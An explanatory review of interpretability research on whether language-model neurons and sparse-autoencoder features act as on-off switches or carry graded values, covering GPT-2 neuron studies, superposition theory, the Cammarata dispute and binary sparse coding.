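*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) makes the most direct case for on-off neurons in a language model. It argues that MLPs perform "binary routing of continuous signals", meaning that the signals are continuous but whether a token needs nonlinear processing is a yes-or-no matter. The evidence comes from running GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 3,072 GELU neurons per layer, on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

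Balogh measured how nonlinearly an MLP processes each token by taking the distance between the MLP's output and that of its best linear approximation. Balogh counted a neuron as firing if its activation exceeded 0.1. In the last layer, seven neurons fired on 75% to 99% of the most linear quarter of tokens, but on only 15% to 26% of the most nonlinear twentieth. An eighth neuron, N2123, fired on 0.4% of the linear tokens and 80.7% of the highly nonlinear ones. Balogh calls the seven "default-ON" neurons and N2123 an "exception handler".

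The main test of binary routing used a different group of eight neurons, without N2123. Balogh trained a simple classifier to predict from these eight whether a token was among the most nonlinear 25%. It was right 79.2% of the time given only which neurons were firing, and 78.8% of the time given their exact activations. Balogh concludes that reducing the activations to on or off loses essentially nothing for this decision.

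But three quarters of the tokens are outside the top 25%, so a classifier that always answers "no" is right about 75% of the time. The on-off version removes about 17% of that classifier's errors and the continuous version about 15%. Neither predicts the decision well, so their similar scores are poor evidence that either contains all the relevant information. The on-off values are computed from the exact activations, so they can't contain more information than the activations do. If the on-off version scored slightly higher, the continuous version probably didn't make full use of the activations.

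Balogh also created the yes-or-no question by splitting off the top quarter of a continuous measure. When Balogh instead predicted a continuous quantity, the length of the MLP's output, the exact activations explained 36% of its variance, compared with 22% for the on-off values. Balogh concludes that magnitude carries information about how large a correction the MLP makes.

### Whether the neurons exclude one another

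Balogh also reports that N2123 is 93–98% "mutually exclusive" with each of the seven default-on neurons and calls this "a hard IF/ELSE". The percentage is the share of tokens on which only one neuron in the pair fires, among tokens on which at least one fires. For N2123 and the default-on neuron N2, it is 95.7%.

Rarely firing neurons score high on this measure even if they are unrelated. N2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens and N2 on 78.3%. If they fired independently, both would fire on 0.113 × 0.783 = 8.8% of tokens and at least one on 80.8%, which gives an exclusivity of 89%. Balogh ran a related check with 1,000 random sets, each containing seven frequently firing neurons and one that rarely fires, and 220 of them had higher exclusivity than the real set.

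The figure still reflects a real association. The two neurons fired together on 18,259 tokens, compared with about 44,200 expected by chance. But N2123 fired on roughly 56,500 tokens, and N2 was also on for about a third of them, whereas under a strict if/else the two would never fire together.

A more distinctive pattern is how N2123 and the size of the MLP's output change with the number of default-on neurons that fire. The table's last column gives the rise in perplexity when Balogh deleted the MLP's entire output. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

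| Default-on neurons firing | Share of tokens | N2123 fires | Length of MLP output | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

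None of the 1,000 random sets came close to this range in N2123's firing rate, and an untrained copy of GPT-2 Small showed no trend at all, so training produced the pattern. The comparison with random sets somewhat favors the real neurons, because Balogh picked them for how much their firing differs between linear and nonlinear tokens. 72% of tokens fall between the two ends of the table, and both the output length and how much deleting the MLP worsens predictions change gradually across all eight rows. That looks more like a continuous range than the "two regimes" Balogh describes.

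### Clustering, removal and larger models

Balogh repeated the analysis with different firing thresholds to show that the choice of 0.1 didn't matter. The results also test whether the activations cluster. If the default-on neurons had two separate levels, their firing rates would be the same for any threshold in the gap between those levels. Instead, the average rate fell from 74.5% at a threshold of 0.1 to 50.9% at 0.5 and 23.4% at 1.0. The activation is therefore below 0.1 about a quarter of the time, between 0.1 and 0.5 another quarter, between 0.5 and 1 slightly more than a quarter, and above 1 the rest, with no gap. Activations between 0.1 and 1 come from inputs between about 0.2 and 1.1, where GELU is still bending, so these neurons spend about half their time in the transition zone. This conflicts with Balogh's suggestion that trained networks use the flat parts of the curve rather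 than the transition zone.

N2123 comes closer to having an off state, since its activation was below 0.01 on 87% of tokens. When it is on, its activation varies too. It exceeded 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens and 1.0 on 6.2%, so almost half of the activations above 0.1 were no higher than 1.0.

N2123 doesn't control anything measurable either. Setting it to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1% in every row of the table, and forcing it on for tokens where all seven default-on neurons fired had no measurable effect. Balogh calls the neuron diagnostic rather than causal. The large effects in the table come from deleting the output of all 3,072 neurons at once, which shows where the MLP matters but not whether its neurons work in two states. Balogh didn't test replacing the neurons' activations with fixed on and off values.

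Another part of the argument is that smooth curves fit the MLP badly. Polynomials of degree two to seven explained at most 6% of the variance in the nonlinear part of layer 9 and at most 26% in layer 11. This rules out low-degree polynomials, but not many other smooth functions. For example, sin(20x) is smooth, but no polynomial of degree seven fits it closely between −1 and 1.

Layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small show no sign of the pattern, and it didn't replicate in GPT-2 Medium or Large. In Medium, neuron 2123 fired on about 2% of tokens regardless of how many of the other seven were on. In Large there was a weak trend, from 1.6% to about 10%. However, Balogh tested neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small, and those numbers don't correspond across separately trained models. The larger models may have their own exception handlers that nobody has looked for. Balogh also suggests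 that sharp switching may be a way for a small network to cope with having too few neurons, which would make it rarer in larger models.

### How many neurons a model needs

More recently, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire studied neurons in a much larger model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is an open mixture-of-experts model with SwiGLU neurons. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. A shared expert runs on every token.

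For each token, the team kept only the strongest 320 of the chosen experts' 4,096 activations in each layer and zeroed the other 92.2%. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd, so strongly negative activations matter as well as strongly positive ones. When a neuron was removed, activations simulated from a description of what it responds to recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored.

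The effect of a 2.9% rise in loss depends on the starting loss. A loss of 2 in natural-log units would rise by 0.058, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 6% on average. Some individual predictions may get much worse.

The 92.2% figure also excludes the shared expert, which the team left unchanged. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the team's rule when the shared expert's neurons are included. Ranking all of these neurons together lowers the share needed for the same rise in loss to 12%.

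The same follow-up tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose about sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite, the other three families of dense models (those without experts), though these families cover narrower ranges of size.

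Both results matter for explaining a model neuron by neuron. Most activations can be ignored on any one token, and Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders. But a list of 286,000 active neurons is still very long, even if each were only on or off.

The router may also make some neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only certain kinds of token, that expert's neurons will respond strongly to only a few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. No one has run this check on the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and that model's router depends less on which token it receives.

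### Why strong activations may still be graded

Zeroing a neuron's weak activations tests only whether those activations can be treated as off. A neuron that is rarely on can still vary in how strongly it activates when it is on. If its strong activations range from 5 to 15, setting them all to 10 introduces errors of up to 5, which matters if later layers use the differences. The experiment by Tigges and colleagues left the strong activations at their exact values, so it couldn't test whether later layers use those differences.

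The rule for choosing which activations to keep selects a fixed number per layer on each token. An activation of 2 may therefore survive on a token where the others are weak and become 0 on a token where they are strong, so the rule isn't a rounding map either. A substitution test would give each neuron a fixed cutoff and a fixed on value. If the loss rose by little more than 2.9%, the neurons would be approximately binary within that error, while a sharp rise would mean that the strong activations are graded.

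Tigges and colleagues' own summary says that the model depends more on a neuron the more strongly it fires, which suggests that activations are graded. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which this work accompanies, describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. If the strength of its response reflects how close the text is to the *Titanic*, reducing the neuron to on or off would discard that information.

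### Activation ranges

How strongly a single neuron activates may even distinguish one concept from another. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) recorded activations in text-classification models separately for each category, such as sport or business news. They use "neuron" for one number in a layer's output vector, rather than for a hidden unit of an MLP, so their neurons don't have the flat off side of ReLU or GELU.

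Within a category, the activations of most units roughly followed a bell curve, and the curves for different categories often had different centres. The overlap between curves varied by unit. In GPT-2, units 480 and 675 were both among the most active 5% for all four topics in a set of news articles, but the topics' curves were partly separate in unit 480 and overlapped completely in unit 675.

To test whether the ranges mattered, Haider and colleagues tried to make a model fail on one category without harming the others. The usual method sets the most active units to zero on every input. Their method sets a unit to zero only when its activation lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target category. On encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, both methods cut GPT-2's accuracy on the target category by about 80 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by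 15.4 points with the usual method and 1.5 points with theirs.

The range method's advantage was less consistent elsewhere. In Llama-3.2-3B, on the same entries, it still lowered accuracy on the other categories by 66 points, compared with 91 for the usual method. For one of the four news topics in GPT-2, the range method lowered the average probability of the correct answer on the other topics by 51 points, while the usual method lowered it by only 4.

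The overlap depends on how far apart the curves are. If two categories have equally wide curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart, the range within 2.5 standard deviations of one centre also covers 69% of the other category. If the centres are five standard deviations apart, it covers 0.6%.

Two-state descriptions fit these units badly because a unit that takes one range of values for sport and another for business is "on" for both. The ranges might be levels of a switch with several positions, or they might be parts of a continuous scale. For example, a unit whose activation rose with how much an article was about money would have a higher average for business than for sport, without having any fixed levels. Replacing every activation in a range with the range's average would test whether differences within the range matter. Haider and colleagues instead set activations to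 zero, which shows that the values in a range matter for a category, but not whether the differences between those values do.

Researchers also disagree about how often a neuron is used for unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

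## How superposition affects yes-or-no and graded features

For years, the usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are almost perpendicular, and a network can use these to store extra features. Each reading of one feature then includes a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, an error called interference. This matters for discreteness because a yes-or-no feature can still be read correctly despite an error that would make a graded one inaccurate.

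### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze n made-up features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then to rebuild the original list. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so the features are graded. With W for the table of weights, whose columns are the features' directions, and b for a list of constants, the output is

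x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, what the network stores depends on how sparse the features are. If they are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each is zero 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

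Suppose a network has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one dimension to store them in. It can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can store x₁ − x₂ and read the features back as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, at 0.7, the readings are 0.7 and 0. Both are correct, because the ReLU removes the interference of −0.7 on the second reading. If both features are active, at 0.7 and 0.4, the readings are 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong.

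Suppose the two features are equally important and each is active with probability p. Storing both causes an error only when both are active, and the average squared error is p²/3. Dropping one feature and always guessing its average value gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. Storing both is therefore better whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.05 its error is 19 times smaller. Without the ReLU, the features would interfere whenever either was active. Storing both would then give an error of 2p/3, which is worse than dropping one.

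With more features, some overlaps have to be positive, and the ReLU alone doesn't remove those. A negative constant in b can, by pushing small positive readings below zero. This is the first place where graded features do worse. In a pentagon of unit vectors, each direction overlaps with its two neighbours by 0.31. To cancel that overlap completely while still reading a full-strength feature as 1, the network has to lengthen the vectors and subtract 0.45, so that a lone feature of strength x gives the reading

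ReLU(1.45x − 0.45)

Features at 0 and 1 are read correctly, but a feature at 0.5 reads as 0.28, and any feature below 0.31 reads as 0. Training produces a compromise between this distortion and interference between features.

So superposition needs features that are rarely active and a nonlinear function to filter the interference. It doesn't need yes-or-no features, since the toy model's features were graded. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. They also found that as sparsity and importance vary, a feature jumps between being dropped, sharing dimensions and having its own dimension, which they call a phase change. How the network stores the feature changes abruptly, but the feature's values can still vary smoothly before and after the change.

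### Reading one feature among many

In a real network many features are active at once, and their interference adds up. Take a space of 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, and give every feature a random direction of length 1. A neuron reads a feature by taking the dot product of the residual stream with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Two random directions have a dot product that averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√768, or 0.036. If k other features are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the reading has noise with a standard deviation of

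√(k/768)

Ten other active features give noise of 0.11, and fifty give 0.26.

If the feature is either 0 or 1, a threshold at 0.5 recovers its value unless the noise exceeds 0.5 in the wrong direction. That happens about once in 170,000 readings when ten other features are active, and 2.5% of the time when fifty are.

If the feature is graded, the threshold doesn't help, because a reading of 0.7 may come from a true value of 0.6 or 0.8. If the feature has eleven possible levels between 0 and 1 and ten other features are active, rounding to the nearest level is wrong about two thirds of the time for the middle levels. With three levels, it is wrong about 3% of the time for the middle one. The noise is smaller if the other features are graded too, since many of them are then weak. If their strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the noise falls from 0.11 to 0.07, but all of it still ends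 up in the answer.

Even when a threshold reads 97% of yes-or-no features correctly, most of the features it reads as on may be inactive. Suppose the network stores 10,000 features and fifty-one are active. With a threshold of 0.5, about 260 inactive features will also read as on, five times the number of active ones. Raising the threshold to 0.75 cuts the false alarms to about 18, but then the network misses 16% of the active features. With only eleven active, a threshold of 0.5 gives a false alarm on about one input in seven. Thresholds therefore work very well up to a certain number of active features, beyond which their accuracy falls quickly.

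The noise comes from reading features one at a time, and doesn't mean the graded values are lost. Anyone who knows which 51 features are active can recover all their strengths exactly, because 768 numbers are more than enough to solve for 51 unknowns. Elhage and colleagues point to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics showing that one can often recover a list of mostly zeros from far fewer measurements than it has entries. But a single neuron can't do this recovery on its own, because it computes only one weighted sum and one simple function of that sum. Training also doesn't assign directions at random, and if a graded feature needs precision, training can give it a direction that overlaps less with the others.

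### Computing with superposed features

Storing features is only useful if the network can compute with them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task called Universal AND. Given m yes-or-no features, at most s of them active at a time, the network must work out whether both features in each pair are active, and a thousand features form 499,500 pairs.

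The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, since for values of 0 and 1

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁ AND x₂

Hänni and colleagues found a method that needs far fewer neurons when m is large. Each neuron receives a random selection of the features, each with weight 1, and subtracts 1 from the total. For example, a neuron that receives features 3, 17, 40 and 88 outputs 0 if at most one of them is active and 1 if exactly two are, so it responds to six pairs. To test whether 3 and 17 are both active, the method averages the outputs of all the neurons that receive both. If both are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If 3 and 40 are active instead, only the few neurons in the group that also receive 40 respond, and the average stays near 0.

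For a maximum error of ε, the number of neurons this takes grows only as a power of log m, divided by ε². If the input features are themselves in superposition, the paper's theorem gives roughly √m/ε², while its abstract gives the larger m^(2/3). These results describe what happens as m becomes very large. The first proof uses (log m)⁸ neurons, ignoring constants and the error. At m = 1,000 that is 5 million, ten times as many as one neuron per pair would require.

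The layer's outputs contain interference, and a second layer built on them would add more. To stop the error from growing, Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correction layer after each computing layer. The correction layer takes a list of yes-or-no features stored with some small interference and returns the same list with the interference divided by a large factor. With these layers, a network of width d can run logic circuits about d^1.5 wide, for a number of steps up to some fixed power of d, with errors on only a negligible fraction of inputs. For d = 768, d^1.5 is about 21,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), done at the same time, established the first lower bounds on how large a network must be for such tasks.

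Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes every pairwise AND readable from its activations. A simple classifier trained to read "A and B" from a network's activations may therefore succeed even if the network doesn't use that combination.

### Where the constructions need yes-or-no inputs

Some of these steps also work for graded inputs. Graded features can be read off almost perpendicular directions, with the noise described above. The argument about random selections of features also partly applies. If only a few features are nonzero, most neurons that receive both x₁ and x₂ receive no other nonzero feature, so their average is close to ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with an error bound of the same size as before.

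But with graded inputs, that formula no longer computes AND. Two features at 0.5 give 0, just as if both were off. Features at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7, which is neither the smaller of the two nor their product. A single neuron that receives three features at 0.4 outputs 0.2, although no two of them would activate it. The layer still computes a definite function, but a network that needed, say, the product of two graded features would need a different construction.

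Error correction depends on yes-or-no values entirely. A simple version for one number uses two ReLUs:

g(z) = ReLU(2z − 0.5) − ReLU(2z − 1.5)

The correction layer sets everything below 0.25 to 0 and everything above 0.75 to 1, so a noisy 0.1 becomes 0 and a noisy 0.9 becomes 1. But a graded value of 0.6 becomes 0.7, then 0.9, then 1, so three corrections turn it into a yes. If every value between 0 and 1 is allowed, no layer can correct noise without also changing correct values, because it can't distinguish a 0.6 that noise has shifted to 0.61 from a correct 0.61. The line attractor in recurrent networks has the same limitation.

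Without correction, errors can grow at every layer. If x₁ and x₂ are each too high by e, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) can be too high by 2e. In the worst case, an error of 0.01 doubles at each layer, reaching 0.32 after five layers and 0.64 after six. The network could start with a smaller error ε, but the number of neurons grows as 1/ε², so each extra layer would need a network four times as wide. Independent errors partly cancel, so they would grow more slowly, by a factor of about √2 per layer.

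Graded computation in superposition is still possible over a few steps. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that compute the absolute values of many numbers in superposition, and these outputs are as graded as the inputs. Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel later extended the mathematics from logic gates to many small neural networks packed into one large network. The packed networks can pass graded values between their layers, but interference then stays low only if they happen to be insensitive to it.

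Most of the theory covers only yes-or-no inputs. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies Universal AND in a toy network, also restricts its inputs to 0 and 1. Hänni and colleagues list this restriction as the first limitation of their own work. They think it plausible that features with continuous values are common in real networks, and leave them to future research. The theory gives a reason why deep computation in superposition would favour yes-or-no features, but it can't be evidence that real networks have such features, because it assumes them.

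### When overlap helps

The arithmetic so far treats interference as random noise. That is reasonable when features occur independently, but in real text they don't. For example, a paragraph that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same form as the toy model on real word statistics. They divided Wikipedia text into about 1.6 million chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. The network had to compress each chunk's 10,000 yes-or-no values and rebuild them. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so a mention of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". Because the two words tend to appear together, this usually made the reading more accurate.

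Suppose, as an extreme case, that two features always have the same value x, and the network stores both along one direction, with vectors of squared length ½. The reading for the first feature is then ½x from the feature itself plus ½x of interference from the second, which adds up to the correct value, x. More generally, Prieto and colleagues showed that if the features vary together so closely that their values fill only m dimensions, a linear network with m dimensions can read all of them without error.

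In this extreme case, x does not have to be 0 or 1. A value of 0.6 is recovered as 0.6 without a threshold or ReLU. Sufficiently strong correlations therefore remove the disadvantage of graded features, although the experiment on Wikipedia used only yes-or-no features.

Networks are pushed towards the solution that uses correlations when they have far fewer dimensions than features, or when training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights. Words clustered by meaning in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions, but weight decay brought them back. Weight decay favours this solution because its weights are smaller. Filtering out interference takes a vector of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. Using correlations requires a total equal only to the number of dimensions, which is a tenth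 as much for 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues had also tried correlated features, with a different result. Their networks tended to store features at right angles if they occurred together, and placed them side by side only when there weren't enough dimensions. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because the earlier experiments used simple pairs and bundles of features, while the correlations in text are concentrated in relatively few dimensions. Prieto and colleagues observed both kinds of solution in an experiment with twelve features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, and with six to ten it switched to opposite pairs.

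Correlated overlap can also cause false positives, because it doesn't average out like random noise. If three seasonal words each overlap with "Christmas" by 0.2, a paragraph about December weather that contains all three raises the reading for "Christmas" by 0.6, enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. Three random directions would typically add about 0.06. Prieto and colleagues found that their networks still used the ReLU and negative constants to suppress such false positives. A substitution test run on average text could easily miss these errors, since they occur when related words appear without the word the feature represents.

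### The dispute over the classic evidence

All of this concerns what networks could do. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who helped introduce the idea of superposition, argued that the best-known evidence that networks actually use superposition was a mistake. One classic example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used it to argue that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

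The other example, published in 2020, was a circuit in the same network in which a car feature seemed to spread over several unrelated dog neurons. If this were superposition, later neurons would have to combine the dog neurons' outputs to recover the car feature. Cammarata reports that nothing in the network uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new one. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for particular kinds. These broader neurons didn't combine unrelated things, although they would be expected to if lack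 of space forced features into superposition.

Cammarata argues that most neurons that still look mixed have grown by a process the essay calls "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These inputs look unrelated unless one knows the neuron's history. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata treats these figures as a rough guide because they depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

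Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, so it has a single function when judged by its output, even though its inputs are unrelated. Their 1% figure for unrelated concepts contributed at once is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, so it supports Cammarata's general picture but does not confirm the 90% figure.

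According to *Media Monitor*, the critics quoted by MIT Technology Review were not persuaded by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

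Potts made his criticism before the technical results appeared. In November, Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, reported that most neurons in their model have a single role or one dominant role, although some have several unrelated ones. This is evidence, but it comes from only one model. Hilton's objection would still apply even if every neuron had a clear meaning, because knowing what the parts mean doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

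The dispute is also narrower than it looks, because neurons can have mixed meanings without superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes ways this can happen. For example, a network may have as many dimensions as features, with the feature directions all at right angles to each other but not lined up with single neurons.

The residual stream can also be in superposition when every MLP neuron has exactly one meaning. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and all of them write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so their output directions cannot all be at right angles. If more than 768 of the neurons' meanings are distinct, the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions, which is superposition. Neurons with clear meanings would make MLPs easier to study, but later layers would still have to read overlapping features from the residual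 stream.

### One meaning, many strengths

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that an MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The vector determines what the neuron contributes, and the activation determines how much. Suppose an activation of 1 in the "John" neuron raises the model's score for that word by 0.5, which multiplies the odds of "John" by 1.6. If later layers don't interfere, an activation of 3 raises the score by 1.5 and multiplies the odds by 4.5. The neuron means the same thing in both cases, but rounding both activations to "on" would change the prediction.

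If Cammarata is right, the case for discreteness may even weaken. The large advantage in reliability that yes-or-no features have over graded ones comes from interference. A neuron that represents one thing with little interference can pass on a graded value accurately, so reducing that value to on or off helps less. The pressure towards discrete values should be strongest where many features share few dimensions and the result has to stay accurate through several more layers of computation.

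## Switch-like and graded features in sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate features that share dimensions. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It gives each feature a number that can take any positive value, but researchers tend to talk about features as switches, for example by saying that the Arabic feature "is on" for a word.

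### The equations

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes a strength for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the dictionary:

x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Each d_i is a direction of length 1, and the other symbols are learned weights and constants. Training minimises

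|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The second term is a sparsity penalty, which increases the loss when features are active. Instead of using this penalty, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to 0.

One can write each feature's strength as f_i = s_i · m_i, where s_i is 0 or 1 and determines whether the feature is active, and m_i is a positive number that determines how strongly. The factor s_i is binary in every SAE because of the SAE's design, whatever the network itself does. Suppose a quantity in the network follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. ReLU turns 84% of its values into exact zeros, so a histogram of the feature has a tall spike at 0, although the quantity itself has no gaps. A TopK SAE also adds jumps. If a feature's strength falls from 3.01 to 2.99 and it drops out of the top k, its contribution falls from 3.01 to 0. Counting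 zeros in an SAE's output therefore doesn't test whether the network's own values cluster.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a formula for how much information the two factors take to describe. With k active features out of D, and B bits for each strength, the description needs at most about

k(B + log₂ D) bits

For a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder with 65 of its 25,000 features active, describing each token takes 1,405 bits, assuming 7 bits per feature strength. About 950 of these bits identify the active features, and 455 give their strengths. Under that assumption, the description would be about a third shorter if every feature were only on or off.

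### A tag and a temperature

Whether a feature's strength matters depends on what the feature represents. For example, the HTML tag that closes a paragraph is either present or absent. If only three tokens ever followed it, in fixed proportions, a feature with a single "on" value could produce those proportions exactly by adding the right amount to each token's score, so varying its strength would not improve the prediction.

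A model might use a feature for the day's temperature to complete "The temperature that day was" with "cold", "mild" or "hot". Suppose the feature's strength a runs from 0 on the coldest days to 10 on the hottest, and the scores are 0 for "cold", a − 3 for "mild" and 2a − 10 for "hot". The softmax then gives "cold" 95% at a = 0, "mild" 79% at a = 5, and "hot" 95% at a = 10. If a researcher rounds a to 0 or 10, "mild" gets 5% at every temperature.

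Both features would have short, clear labels, and both act along a fixed direction. Only the tag survives rounding.

If a graded feature adds to the token scores in proportion to its strength, as features do in a one-layer model, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities can only rise or only fall as the feature gets stronger. If writers call both freezing and scorching days "unbearable", the ratio of "unbearable" to "mild" has to fall and then rise as the temperature increases, which takes at least two features. An SAE would then split temperature into several features, none of which is the temperature itself.

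### What weak activations mean

Arabic script is nearly as clear-cut as the HTML tag, and Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for it in detail. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% when the activation is above 5, but only 25% when the feature is barely active.

A share of 25% is still about 190 times the base rate, so even a weak activation is evidence of Arabic. The other 75% could come from interference. Bricken and colleagues also suggest that an SAE's direction may differ slightly from the one the network uses, which would mostly distort the weak readings. Other features show the same pattern. When one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, the features' stronger activations fitted their labels better than the weaker ones.

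The weak activations still affect the output. Bricken and colleagues found that removing the Arabic feature worsened predictions of Arabic text where the feature had been moderately or strongly active, with larger effects where it had been stronger. This is expected in a one-layer model, because nothing between the feature and the token scores acts as a threshold, and the normalisation step only rescales. So the Arabic feature is graded, even though being in Arabic script is a yes-or-no property.

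### Forcing features to be on or off

Weak activations worry researchers because they may carry information that no label covers. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a feature in the small language model SmolLM2-135M that fires inside the documentation of Python code in the top seven tenths of its range. In the lower tenths it also fires in all sorts of text that has nothing to do with code. To get rid of such activations, they trained coders in which every active feature has strength exactly 1:

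x̂ = W_dec · Binarise[TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)] + b_dec

Most of their coders were transcoders, which have the same structure as SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. To measure how interpretable the features were, they had the language model Llama 3.1 write a label for each of 400 features from 40 examples. Llama then had to use the label to tell 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 random ones that did not.

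On SmolLM2-135M, the binary features matched or beat the continuous ones on interpretability when every feature counted equally. But replacing the model's activations with the coders' output harmed its predictions more when the coders were binary. The binary coders also had more features that fired extremely often, and these were hard to interpret. The most frequent fired on over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted the scores by how often each feature fired, the continuous coders scored slightly higher.

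They conclude that the uninterpretable information had moved from weak activations into frequent features, and they don't recommend binary coders for most purposes. They suspect that some mixing of meanings is impossible to remove, but say they can't prove it.

This result may not extend to larger models. In the paper's only run on SmolLM2-1.7B, which is over ten times larger than the small model, the binary coder scored higher even with frequency weighting, by 0.80 to 0.66 on one version of the test and 0.70 to 0.67 on the other. After fine-tuning, binary coders were also better at detecting given concepts from a few features in three of four layers of the small model.

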